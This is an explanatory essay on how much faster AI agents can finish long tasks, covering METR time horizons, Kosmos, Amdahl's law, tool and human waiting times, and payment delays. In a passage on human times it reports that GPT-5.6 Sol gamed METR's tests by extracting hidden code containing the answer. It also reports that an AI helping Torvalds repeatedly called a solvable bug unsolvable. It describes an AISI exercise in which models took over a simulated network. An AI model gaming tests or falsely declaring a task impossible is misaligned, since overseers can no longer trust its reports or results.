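The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out long attacks on simulated computer networks. One exercise, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester* (Bowley, 2026) reports AISI's estimate that a human expert would need 14 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. In AISI's later tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the exercise in 6 of 10 attempts and a second exercise, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10.

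AISI plots the number of completed steps against the tokens a model uses, so its results can't be converted into a ratio of hours. Bowley also points out that the model began inside the network, which had no active security monitoring or defensive tools. Real defenders would delay the model and perhaps give it reasons to go slowly.

The table sets these cases side by side.

| Case | Agent's wall-clock time | Human help during the work | Human-equivalent time | Ratio |
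|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos, by collaborators' estimate | Up to 12 hours | None until the run ends | 6.14 months (1,068 hours) | 89 |
| Kosmos, by counting tasks | Up to 12 hours | None until the run ends | 4.1 months (713 hours) | 59 |
| Attack on HAWK | 60 hours | One researcher, mostly managing | No estimate | Unknown |
| Attack on seven-round AES | About a week | A few messages of encouragement | No estimate | Unknown |
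| Local smoothing, Lean version | About a day | Not stated | No estimate | Unknown |
| "The Last Ones" | Counted in tokens | None | 14 hours (AISI's estimate) | Unknown |

Kosmos is the only case here with a ratio, which compares a measured time with an estimated one, since nobody did the six months of work.

### What the Kosmos ratio includes

People with an interest in the result made the two Kosmos estimates. The lead authors work for Edison Scientific, which built Kosmos, and the author list includes scientists from groups whose data it analysed. Even if they were honest, it is hard to judge how long a finding would have taken once you have seen it. The seven answers also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.49 months. One standard deviation either side of the average gives ratios from 53 to 125.

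The task count could overstate how much human work Kosmos replaced, because it measures how long a person would need to copy everything Kosmos did, including reading 1,500 papers in full. A good scientist might have reached the same finding after reading forty. The collaborators' estimate avoids this problem because it starts from the findings, and it was higher, so the task count may not be too generous.

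The ratio of human time to agent time also depends on how long the run lasts. The collaborators judged the work at cycles 5, 10 and 20. Their estimate of human time roughly doubled between cycle 5 and cycle 20, while the number of cycles quadrupled. If every cycle takes equally long, the agent did about three months of human work in the first three hours and another three months in the next nine. That is still very fast, but it suggests that a ratio from a short run will overstate what a longer run can do, which makes it hard to extrapolate from hours of agent work to a whole plan.

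Much of the 59-fold speedup comes from running copies in parallel. Kosmos runs 202 tasks in 20 cycles, or about ten at once, so a fairer human comparison is a team of ten who split up each cycle's tasks and meet to plan the next. A literature search covers about 42 papers, which would take a person ten and a half hours to read, and most cycles include at least one search. If the longest task in every cycle takes that long, the team needs about 208 hours for 20 cycles. That is 17 times Kosmos's 12 hours, not far above the 10 to 15 times human speed at which ordinary customers get text from the leading models in 2026.

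The AES agents produced a billion tokens in about a week. At 68 tokens a second, roughly the speed of Claude Fable 5, a single stream would have needed 170 days, so about 24 streams must have run at once on average. Quanta Magazine reported that in September 2026 OpenAI used a group of 10,000 agents to show that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down.

### Failures, preparation and checking

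A list of successes is little evidence of how often an agent succeeds. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined OpenAI's release of hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers in October. The model tried about 4,000 open problems and produced results on 372 of them, 63% of which were complete solutions. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. If the failures took as long as the successes, the total was about 32 hours of computing per result.

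That is still cheap, and since the attempts can run in parallel, the failures need not delay anything. Failures matter more in a plan, because a mathematician can be happy with whichever 372 problems are solved, but someone following a plan needs its particular steps to work. At these rates, any particular problem had about one chance in eleven of being solved, though these were famous open problems and most steps in a plan are much easier. Kosmos has a milder version of this difficulty, because separate runs on the same data may not reach the same discoveries.

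People also did a lot of work before Kosmos started. It gave its best results when scientists gave it clean, well-labelled data, and in early trials the way they had prepared the data changed what it found. Collecting the data took even longer. For the study of cooled mice, researchers injected a virus into the animals' brains and waited at least three weeks before checking that it had worked. Another dataset came from mice up to 28 months old, so the oldest took more than two years to age.

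Someone then has to check the results. A Kosmos report contains three or four discoveries with about 25 claims each. If a fifth of the claims are wrong, the reader has to find 15 to 20 errors among 75 to 100 claims. Mitchener and colleagues describe this as slow work that needs expertise, though it helps that each claim links to the code or paper behind it.

Anthropic's AES result gives the clearest figures. The agents took a week to find the attack. Two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct, partly because they were not cryptographers and had to learn the subject. They and their colleagues spent several hundred hours learning, checking and writing. Finding the attack instantly would have saved only one week out of about five.

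However, not every user needs this much checking. Anthropic wanted to publish, and a false claim about a famous cipher would have been embarrassing. An agent that only has to use an attack can test it by running it, provided the attack is practical to run, which this one was not.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of how much work agents can do. As its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first estimates how long each task in a set takes a human expert. It then records which tasks an agent completes and fits an S-shaped curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The agent's *time horizon* is the human time at which that chance is 50%. An agent that completes nearly all ten-minute tasks and half of the five-hour ones has a horizon of five hours.

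Like the autonomy time that Chen and colleagues define, the horizon does not include how long the agent takes. It measures how large a job can get before the agent is more likely to fail than succeed. This matters for the speed argument because a fast agent does not compress jobs that take people three weeks if it usually fails at them.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days (4.3 months), but it was already running short of tasks that the newest models failed.

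Twenty-seven hours is a little over three working days. Reaching the 120 hours of work in the three-week plan would take slightly more than two further doublings. If the trend continued, public models would have an even chance of completing a task of that length and this kind in the summer of 2027.

METR also compared agents with human experts in RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark that gave both equal time on seven AI research tasks. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when given two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when given a total of 32 hours, spread over several attempts. The agents of 2024 made quick progress and then stalled, so their speed helped least on long jobs.

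By late 2026 that had changed for programming. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. In a separate pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours of active working time to make a program run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, so they were 1.8 times as fast. This ratio compares one AI with another and counts only the hours when a person was working, so it can't be compared directly with Kosmos's 59 or 89. But people did the work in both groups, and the ratio is much smaller than those that come from asking experts to imagine the work.

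### How good are the human times?

Properly measuring how long people take is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on LessWrong, calculates that two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost a million dollars. Almost nobody will pay for such measurements on jobs that take weeks, so the human times that matter most to the speed argument are mostly estimates.

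The measured times also have problems. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, notes that METR averages only the successful human attempts, which leaves out the hours people spent failing. Counting those hours raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. People also work at different speeds. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a ten-hour horizon could be anywhere from about four to 23 hours. The doubling time barely changes, so the trend is much more reliable than any single horizon.

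Human time is an uneven measure of how hard a task is for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AIs as tasks that take people thirty. Above thirty minutes, difficulty rises steadily with human time. So an agent's speedup over people on half-hour jobs is a poor guide to what it can do with jobs that take people a month.

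When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it caught the model exploiting flaws in the tests more often than any other public model it had tried on the same software. In one case the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. Cheating would also distort wall-clock times, because a model can finish very quickly by copying the answer.

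Outside METR's tests, agents appear to manage much shorter jobs. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons Naam inferred from METR's results with data on AI's daily use inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. At that ratio, a 33-hour horizon based on METR's tests would correspond to about one hour at OpenAI. Different definitions of a task may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Real office work is also closer to planning than METR's tests are, because nobody has written down exactly what success means.

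### Work that a computer can check

Almost every success in this section came from digital work with a quick, reliable test of the result. Lean, for example, accepts or rejects a proof. The agents and the researcher could run the HAWK attack from start to finish in a few hours on a weakened practice version and see that it worked. The AES attack was far too large to run, so people had to spend a month checking it by reading. The two attacks make a rather good comparison because the same model produced both in the same project.

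Quick tests also help because developers can train models on them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster recent progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Its caveat is that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose answers are harder to check. Similarly, in Kosmos's reports, the statements that anyone could test by rerunning an analysis were the most accurate, and the interpretations were the least accurate.

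METR's November update included a few tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Another asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. Planning three weeks of real-world work seems closer to these tasks than to proving a theorem, because the planner has to decide what is worth doing and may not learn for days whether the decision was good.

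## Why faster thinking shortens a task only up to a limit

An agent that thinks faster still waits just as long for its tools, so waiting takes up a growing share of the job. Amdahl's law, which goes back to a 1967 argument by IBM computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the speedup of a whole job when only part of it gets faster.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl was writing about computers with many processors. Part of any program has to run in sequence, and extra processors don't speed up that part. The same arithmetic applies whenever only part of a job speeds up.

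Take the job's original duration as 1. Let *p* be the share of it that speeds up, and *s* the number of times faster that share becomes. The fast part now takes *p*/*s* and the rest still takes 1 − *p*, so:

gain = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

As *s* grows, *p*/*s* shrinks towards zero but 1 − *p* stays the same, so the gain can never exceed 1 ÷ (1 − *p*). Suppose someone drives for 20 minutes to catch a ferry that takes 40 minutes to cross. A car twice as fast cuts the journey from 60 minutes to 50, a gain of 1.2. Even a car that arrived instantly would only cut it to 40, a gain of 1.5.

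For a plan, hours are easier to work with than shares. Let *W* be the human-equivalent time of the agent's own work, *s* its speed-up over a person, and *C* the hours of waiting on the critical path. The plan then takes this much wall-clock time:

*T* = *W*/*s* + *C*

The table compares two plans that each contain 120 hours of work, the same amount as the three-week plan. One also contains 240 hours of waiting, and the other contains only 2.

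| Speed of the agent | 120 hours of work, 240 of waiting | 120 hours of work, 2 of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed, no breaks | 360 hours | 122 hours |
| *s* = 10 | 252 hours | 14 hours |
| *s* = 100 | 241.2 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Infinitely fast | 240 hours | 2 hours |

Going from 10 to 100 times human speed saves 10.8 hours in both plans, which shortens the first by 4% and the second by 77%. Estimating whether a plan will take ten days or an afternoon therefore requires knowing how long the agent has to wait, as well as how fast it thinks.

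Thinking and waiting take equal time when *s* = *W*/*C*. In the second plan, that happens at 60 times human speed, and going faster can save at most two more hours. In the first plan, it happens at half of human speed, so even an agent thinking at human speed would spend most of the plan waiting.

The formula assumes that the agent is idle while it waits. If the agent can do other useful work during that time, the plan gets shorter, but never shorter than *C*. In the first plan, at 100 times human speed, working while waiting would save at most 1.2 of the 241.2 hours. Premise 2 of the speed argument amounts to the claim that *C* is small to begin with, and premise 3 to the claim that the agent can make it small.

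### One model at two speeds

The cleanest test of the formula would be to run the same model on the same tasks at two speeds, as Cerebras did with GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval. Ultrafast generates text 14 times as fast as the standard speed, so *s* = 14, and Er reports an end-to-end speedup of 5.6 times.

Solving Amdahl's formula for *p* gives about 0.885, so a job that took 100 minutes at standard speed would have spent 88.5 minutes generating text and 11.5 minutes on everything else. Ultrafast cut the 88.5 minutes to 6.3 and left the other 11.5 unchanged, for a total of just under 18. Even an infinitely fast model could speed up this job by no more than a factor of 8.7.

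The next speedup would save much less time than the last one. On Ultrafast the model spends only about a third of the job generating text, so if Cerebras doubled the generation speed again, the job would fall from about 18 minutes to 15.

This estimate assumes that the model wrote the same amount both times, that it generated text 14 times faster throughout, and that nothing else about the job changed. The speed assumption is the weakest, because 14 is a maximum. If the average speedup was 10, *p* would be 0.91 and the limit 11.5. If it was 7, the limit would be 24. The estimated limit of 8.7 could therefore be much too low.

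Cerebras, which sells the chips, also ran the test itself on 31 July 2026. It used a medium reasoning setting in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A higher setting would probably make the model write more between tool calls, which would raise both *p* and the limit. Office tasks that Cerebras did not choose to advertise might gain less.

### Where agents' time goes

Several groups have measured how much of an agent's running time goes to the model and how much to everything else. Each measurement gives the same kind of limit, because even if the model took no time, the time spent on everything else would remain.

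Coding agents spend much of their time running programs. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 144 software tasks with two fairly small models. The model accounted for 40–45% of total time and tools for 13–24%. The remaining 31–48% went on starting up the agent and its container, the sealed-off workspace where it runs programs. An infinitely fast model would have made these tasks only 1.7 to 1.8 times faster. One task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds in three runs, so chance made about as much difference as an infinitely fast model would have.

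That limit is low partly because the tasks were short. Half took about eight minutes or less. A container starts only once per task, so a few minutes of start-up would hardly matter in a run that lasts all day. Excluding start-up, tools took 20% of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 35% with GLM-4.7-Flash, which raises the limits on speedup to about 5 times and 2.9 times.

Start-up can't explain the low limits reported in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026). Its agents worked on four scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images or recognising a certain kind of DNA sequence. To do well on most of them, the agent had to find a published specialist model, work out how to run it and, in one case, train it further. Tools took 54–73% of the time across five models, so an infinitely fast model would make the runs only 1.4 to 1.9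 times faster.

Three of those models came from the same family. The smallest generated tokens 1.8 times as fast as the largest (127 a second against 70) but took only 18% more steps a minute. It also used more steps in total, with a median of 36 when it had twenty minutes, against 24 for the largest. A faster model doesn't necessarily finish sooner, because it may use the extra speed to try more things.

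Other agents spend most of their time running the model. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, ran Claude Code with two open models on five benchmarks, and the model took 71–98% of the time. On one set of data-analysis questions it took at least 96%, so a faster model could speed up the task by at most 25 to 50 times. On GAIA, a set of general questions that often need web searches, tools took up to 29% of the time, which lowers the limit to about 3.5 times.

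Yuan and colleagues counted the work of subagents (helpers that the main agent starts) as tool time. On GAIA, a subagent call lasted 5 to 15 minutes on average, depending on the model. Much of that time went to the subagent's own thinking, which a faster model would also shorten, so the true limit for GAIA is probably higher than 3.5.

Bai, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *SPORK*, also tested GAIA and found that tools took 19% of the time. Tools took 16% in simulated customer-service work, where the researchers set an artificial two-second delay, and 37% on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web searches. If tool times stayed the same, even instant thinking would make these tasks at most 5.3, 6.3 and 2.7 times as fast, respectively. Half of the tool calls on BrowseComp finished within 1.2 seconds, but one in twenty took 70 seconds or more. The duration of a plan with many such calls would depend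 heavily on the slow ones.

Park, Kondrashov and colleagues (2026) compared three harnesses in *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* and found that tools took 13–48% of the time and the harness took up to 9%. A faster model doesn't speed up either part.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking are the extreme case. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2026) timed two such agents running on models from 2025. Model calls took about 94% of the time for one and 99% for the other, while screenshots and clicks took 1–3%. In one task, an agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which a person with basic skills should manage in under 30 seconds. If the average shares held for this task, the agent would have finished it in 8 to 43 seconds with an infinitely fast model.

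All of these studies used benchmarks. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,300 real sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex in their daily work. Between a user's request and the agent's final answer, tools took about 60% of the time and the model 41%, with a slight overlap. With an infinitely fast model, the answers would have arrived 1.7 times as fast.

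| Work | Measured by | Model's share of the time | Greatest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific tasks with specialist models | Wiedmann and colleagues | 27–46% | 1.4–1.9 |
| Short coding tasks, with start-up | Zheng and colleagues | 40–45% | 1.7–1.8 |
| Developers' real requests | Zhu and colleagues | 41% | 1.7 |
| Three harnesses on three benchmarks | Park and colleagues | at most 52–87% | at most 2.1–7.7 |
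| Web searches and customer service | Bai and colleagues | 63–84% | 2.7–6.3 |
| Five benchmarks with open models | Yuan and colleagues | 71–98% | 3.4–50 |
| GDPval office tasks | Er | 88% (inferred) | 8.7 |
| Clicking through desktop programs | Abhyankar and colleagues | 94–99% | 17–94 |

The figures vary partly because the work differs. Training a specialist model keeps a chip busy for minutes, while a click takes an instant. The figures also vary because the studies differ on whether start-up and subagents count as waiting.

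The share of time spent on tools also depends on the speed of the model being tested. Two of the studies use Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. Tools took at most 18% of the time for Yuan and colleagues but up to 48% for Park and colleagues, whose model uses only a small fraction of its weights for each token and so probably writes much faster. When the model is faster, the same tools take up a larger share of the total time. For this reason, Bai and colleagues expect waiting for tools to become the main limit on agents' speed. The high limits in the lower rows therefore partly reflect slow models.

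### What the limits mean against a person

These figures compare an infinitely fast agent with the same agent today, whereas the speed argument compares it with a person. The comparison with a person favors the agent more, because today's agent already thinks faster than people do.

Zhu and colleagues found that agents on coding jobs spent 41% of their time thinking and 59% waiting for tools, so a 100-minute job would include 59 minutes of waiting. The models in their data generated roughly 34 to 47 tokens a second, about ten times the speed of a person thinking at 200 words a minute. That person would need 410 minutes to do the same thinking and, if the tools took just as long, 59 minutes of waiting, or 469 minutes in all. The agent is therefore 4.7 times as fast as the person, and an agent that thought infinitely fast would be 7.9 times as fast because it would still have to wait for the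 tools. A plan that would take a person 120 hours of such work, including the waits, would take an agent at least 15 hours.

That is much longer than the 40 minutes estimated from Ultrafast's text speed alone, but still less than a day. Tool calls weaken the case for hundredfold compression much more than the case for fitting three weeks of digital work into one continuous run.

Waiting for tools also weakens the argument that an agent running at 170 times human speed would still finish sooner than a person if it succeeded only once in twenty attempts. On the coding job above, each attempt would take 61 minutes, nearly all of it in tools. Twenty attempts in a row would take more than 20 hours, while the person would finish in under eight. The agent could start all twenty at once if they did not interfere with each other, which is easy when each attempt has its own copy of a program and much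 harder when, for example, they all involve emailing the same supplier.

Zheng and colleagues found that in at least 85% of tasks, the agent ran the same test command three or more times in a row. These repetitions took 7% of the total time with one model and 21% with the other, and the longest series had 56 runs.

### Pauses for the user

Zhu and colleagues measured the real coding sessions from beginning to end and found that pauses for the user took 92.3% of the time, the model 3.3% and tools 4.8%. The average session lasted 8.2 hours, and the agent was active for about 40 minutes of it. An infinitely fast model would have shortened the average session by 16 minutes.

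The average is misleading because half the sessions had only one request, and therefore no pauses, while a few stayed open for days. When Zhu and colleagues capped each pause at an hour, the user's share fell to 64.3%, but pauses were still the largest item by far.

Most of this time is not part of the task. If a developer asks for a bug fix and goes to lunch, the agent waits an hour because the developer chose to work that way. An agent told to finish the whole project without asking would avoid this wait and complete the average session's work in about 40 minutes, a twelfth of the time, without thinking any faster.

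Some pauses are required by the task itself. If only the customer knows what happened before the program crashed, any agent would have to ask and wait for an answer, and so would a person who took over the job.

Many pauses fall between these two cases because the user spends them working. She reads the result, tries it out and decides what to ask for next. An agent working alone would have to do this itself, at its own speed, so the pause moves from *C* to *W* in the formula. This helps only if the agent does the work well, and agents have looked weakest at deciding what to do next.

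Approvals are also hard to classify. For about 250,000 of Codex's tool calls, Zhu and colleagues could compare the time from call to result with the time the tool spent running. Of the 418 hours from call to result, the tools were not running for 78. Zhu and colleagues suspect that some of that time was spent waiting for permission. Whoever deploys the agent decides whether it needs permission, so the same plan can have quite different values of *C* under two operators.

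So the 92.3% figure is weak evidence against the speed argument, which is about an agent that carries out a plan on its own. It does show how much of today's delay comes from how people use agents, and people could remove much of that delay by asking to be consulted less often.

### Eighteen reboots

A bug that Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, fixed in August 2026 shows both kinds of waiting. According to *Torvalds* (Cornelißen, 2026), Intel's graphics driver rounded a memory boundary up when it should have rounded it down, so the computer handed out memory that belonged to the graphics card's compression hardware. That hardware then overwrote whatever was stored there. The screen stayed black while the login program restarted over and over. The fault disappeared after someone restarted the program by hand, which made it harder to study.

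The correction changed a single word of code. Finding it took 18 reboots and 24 patches that made the driver report more about what it was doing. An AI wrote the patches and analysed the results. Torvalds credits the AI with much of the "grunt-work" in his note on the change, which Willison (2026) reproduces.

None of these accounts gives the length of a reboot. If each took three minutes, including the check for the black screen, the 18 took 54 minutes. A model that thought instantly would still have needed that time, because faster thinking shortens only the time between reboots. Nakamura (2026), in *4,400 tokens a second will not fix your agent’s last 18 boots*, makes this point by contrasting the bug with Cerebras's CS-4, which generates more than 4,400 tokens a second with a mid-sized open model.

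There were more patches than reboots, so some reboots presumably tested several changes at once. An agent that planned better could have combined more changes and might have needed fewer reboots, but one that made the same choices faster would still have needed all 18.

Torvalds also had to push the AI to keep working, much as the agents in Anthropic's AES project had to be pushed. He writes that it told him several times that the problem was unsolvable and that they should just write a report. Without him the run would have been much shorter but would have ended without a fix. Nakamura adds that a fast agent working on a bad idea can make many useless tool calls before anyone notices.

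### Rebuilding the tools

People who expect large gains from speed reply that today's tools are slow because designers built them for people. Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI* (2026) reports a conversation between Jeff Dean and Bill Dally, the chief scientists of Google and Nvidia. Dean said that programmers rarely worry about how long a compiler takes to start, but that such delays will matter to agents that work far faster than people. He said that coding tools were already changing and that business software would have to follow, so that agents can access the contents of spreadsheets and documents directly. Dally hoped to run fairly large models at 10,000 to 20,000 tokens a second. At that speed, delays from slow tools would take up an even larger share of an agent's time.

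Dean is right about the typical step. In the median step that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the model took 4.9 seconds and the tools took 0.1 seconds. If the model were 100 times faster, it would take about 0.05 seconds, which is less time than the tools take.

The total time depends much more on a few slow calls than on the many fast ones. The 4% of tool calls that lasted longer than a minute made up 85% of all tool time. With Claude Code, 70% of calls finished within a second, and they took less than 1% of the time. A compiler that starts instantly would barely shorten these sessions. Three quarters of Codex's measured tool time went to a single tool, which mostly waits for a command that is already running.

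Shortening those calls means making the programs themselves run faster, which is possible for a lot of software. Zheng and colleagues' agents spent 45–73% of their command-running time on tests, which engineers can often split across many machines. An agent can also write a smaller test that checks only what it changed. Programs that train a model or simulate a physical system are harder to speed up because they need the computation, though more or better chips would help.

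Speeding up the tools as well could have a large effect. In the coding job with 41 minutes of thinking and 59 of tool use, a model ten times faster would make the whole job 1.6 times faster, and tools ten times faster would make it 2.1 times faster. Both together would make it ten times faster, since every part of the job would speed up by that much. The limits in the table therefore hold only while tool speed stays the same.

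An agent can also start a tool before it has finished thinking, as in a system built by Bai and colleagues. Soon after the model begins to reason, a second stream from the same model predicts which tool it will use, and the system starts that tool early if the model seems confident. The prediction was right 75–99.6% of the time, depending on the benchmark. On GAIA, the method cut the median time per question by 10%, from 34.7 to 31.2 seconds, and the time for the slowest one in twenty questions by 18%.

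The saving depends on slow thinking, however. The tool runs while the model is still reasoning, so a model that reasons 14 times faster leaves a fourteenth as much time for that overlap and hides less of the wait. Bai and colleagues found that the benefit disappears when the model does not reason at length before it acts.

Neither method shortens waits that the agent's operator does not control. If a website takes ten seconds to respond or limits requests per hour, only its owner can change that. Some owners will, because they want agents as customers, but others may slow agents down on purpose.

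For a whole plan, the benefit of faster tools depends on how much of *C* is spent running programs. Suppose that in the plan with 240 hours of waiting, programs take 2 hours and replies, payments and deliveries take the rest. Tools that ran ten times faster would save 1.8 hours out of ten days. In the plan with only 2 hours of waiting, if all of it is spent running programs, the same improvement would cut the total time for an agent thinking at 100 times human speed from 3.2 hours to 1.4.

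## Waiting for people, payments and physical processes

Replies, payments and deliveries took up nearly all of the 240 hours of waiting in that plan. They all count towards *C* in the formula *T* = *W*/*s* + *C*, but how far anyone can shorten them depends on what causes the wait. A supplier may take a day to answer because she is asleep, a payment may take three days because the bank is shut, and a coat of paint may take a day because it has to dry.

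### People

*Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (Kooti, Aiello and colleagues, 2015) analysed 16 billion emails to and from two million Yahoo Mail users. It measured reply times only between pairs of people who had each answered the other at least five times, which kept out spam and automatic messages. The most common reply time was two minutes. Half of all replies came within 47 minutes and more than 90% within a day, but a few took weeks, which raised the average to about 19 hours.

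An agent that needs ten replies in a row should plan by the average reply time, not the median, since one slow reply holds up everything after it. Ten replies would take under eight hours at the median but eight days at the average. The average email thread in the data had 3.76 emails, so 2.76 replies, and lasted 53 hours. That is about 19 hours per reply, close to the average reply time.

Asking several people at once greatly shortens the wait when any one answer will do. A third of the replies came within 15 minutes. If an agent wrote to ten suppliers who would all eventually reply, and each independently had a one-in-three chance of replying within 15 minutes, the chance of at least one reply in that time would be 98%. The chances are not independent if it is 3 a.m. and all ten are asleep, so the agent would do better to pick suppliers in several time zones.

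These figures cover only messages that got a reply, between people who already knew each other. Users answered about 25% of their incoming email on quiet days and under 5% on days when around 100 messages arrived. Much of that email was advertising, but a stranger's enquiry is still probably less likely to get a reply than a friend's. The median reply time was 56 minutes for emails with attachments and 32 minutes for those without. Longer emails also generally took longer to answer, so an agent should probably keep its enquiries to half a page, even though it can write much longer ones quickly.

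Work email is no quicker. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, studied 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms, who took 16.4 hours on average to reply to an email. Time off work alone could cause a wait nearly that long. If someone worked nine to five on weekdays, replied instantly while at her desk and received messages at random times, her average reply would still take about 15 hours, because every weeknight is a gap of 16 hours and every weekend one of 64. Real messages arrive mostly during working hours, so the 16.4 hours must also include plenty of ordinary delay.

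The *American Time Use Survey* (2026) found that employed people in the US worked an average of 5.02 hours a day in 2025, counting all seven days, or about 35 of the 168 hours in a week. People slept for about nine hours a day. An agent's operator might pay someone to work a night shift, but payment won't much reduce how long people sleep.

Dillon and colleagues tested whether AI changes how people work by giving half of the workers in their trial Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant built into email, documents and video meetings. Regular users spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, or 31% less time, but their replies went out only about half an hour sooner, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The trial ran in 2023 and 2024, and the assistant drafted replies only when asked, so the trial is weak evidence about an agent that answers email by itself. It is better evidence that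 faster writing barely shortens the wait when most of the wait comes before anyone starts writing.

Documents follow the same pattern. Those with one author took 158 hours from creation to completion, and those with several took 288 hours, or 12 days. The workers averaged 1.6 hours a week in Word and finished about three quarters of a document a week, so they spent roughly two hours typing and reading per document. Co-authors' time would add to that, but documents still sit idle for nearly all of the time between creation and completion. Copilot cut the completion time of co-written documents by about a quarter among regular users, perhaps because it helped them keep up with their colleagues' edits.

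Faster agents have not made meetings shorter. An hour of speech at 160 words a minute contains at most 9,600 words, which a model at standard speed could write in about four minutes. The people at the meeting would still need 32 minutes to read them, so replacing talk with text would roughly halve the wait at best. Interrupting people gets a quicker response than email, but not an instant one. In *What Impacts the Quality of the User Answers* (2024), a study that sent questions to people's phones, participants answered half of the questions within 20 minutes. The median response time was 16 minutes for people who were alone and 33 for people with others.

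Even work done entirely on computers can wait for people. Programmers usually ask a colleague to review a change before it joins the main program. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, found that changes written by people took 3.9 hours to be accepted, while changes written by GitHub Copilot, a coding agent, took 17.2 hours. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that reviewers merged changes from all of the agents faster than people's, on average, possibly because the agents' changes were smaller and more focused. Most changes in the 2025 study had no explicit review, so the wait depends heavily on each project's habits.

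Faster agents can also lengthen the queue for review. Li, Zhang and Hassan describe a developer who submitted 164 changes with an agent's help in five days, nearly as many as people had submitted to the same project in the previous three and a half years. One programmer quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of developers' online discussions, says a careful review takes 45 minutes. At that rate, one reviewer would need 16 working days for all 164 changes, though many were probably small enough to need much less time. Some developers in the discussions report that teams shorten the queue by reading less carefully or by sending only risky changes to a person. Automated reviewers comment within minutes, although developers disagree about how many bugs they miss.

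Automation cuts waiting the most when the other side of the conversation is automated too. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) analysed logs of conversations with AI chatbots and found that the median reply took 6 seconds to arrive in full, while one in twenty took longer than 43 seconds. The median chatbot reply was about 470 times faster than the median email reply between people, and a chatbot, like the agent, is available at any hour. If a supplier lets a chatbot answer questions and quote prices, a ten-message exchange that averaged eight days could take a minute or two. The agent still has to wait if the supplier requires a manager to approve the order.

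### Payments and permissions

A bank transfer moves no physical object, so it could technically finish after a few seconds of computing. But an ordinary euro transfer takes up to one business day, according to *SEPA Instant Credit Transfer*, a page from Austria's central bank (OeNB). Banks handle these transfers only during business hours, so the money can take up to three calendar days to arrive, according to an EU text quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *EU: Instant Payments Rules Gradually Come Into Effect*.

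The EU has now removed most of this wait by law. Under the Instant Payments Regulation, an instant transfer has to reach the recipient's account within 10 seconds (Taylor Wessing, 2025), at any hour of any day. Banks in the euro area had to start receiving such payments in January 2025 and sending them that October. Banks in other EU countries have until January 2027 to start receiving them, according to the European Central Bank. A payment that would have taken a whole weekend is now about 26,000 times faster, a far bigger speed-up than any model's. The regulation also requires banks to check their customers against sanctions lists at least once a day, so the check need not delay each payment.

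The United States is moving more slowly with the Fedwire Funds Service, its system for large payments between banks. The Federal Reserve Board (2025) announced that Fedwire would run 22 hours a day from Sunday to Friday, including weekday holidays, but not until 2028 or 2029. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Fedwire® Funds Service and National Settlement Service Resource Center* describes this as an interim step that could lead to opening every day of the year. Until Fedwire opens every day, a large payment that an agent prepares on a Saturday has to wait.

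Opening hours can erase a fast agent's lead. Suppose a fast agent finishes its payment instructions at 2 a.m. on Saturday and a slow one finishes 54 hours later, at 8 a.m. on Monday. If the bank starts processing at 9 a.m. on Monday, both payments go out together. A plan with many such steps tends to move forward one business day at a time, almost regardless of how fast the agent thinks.

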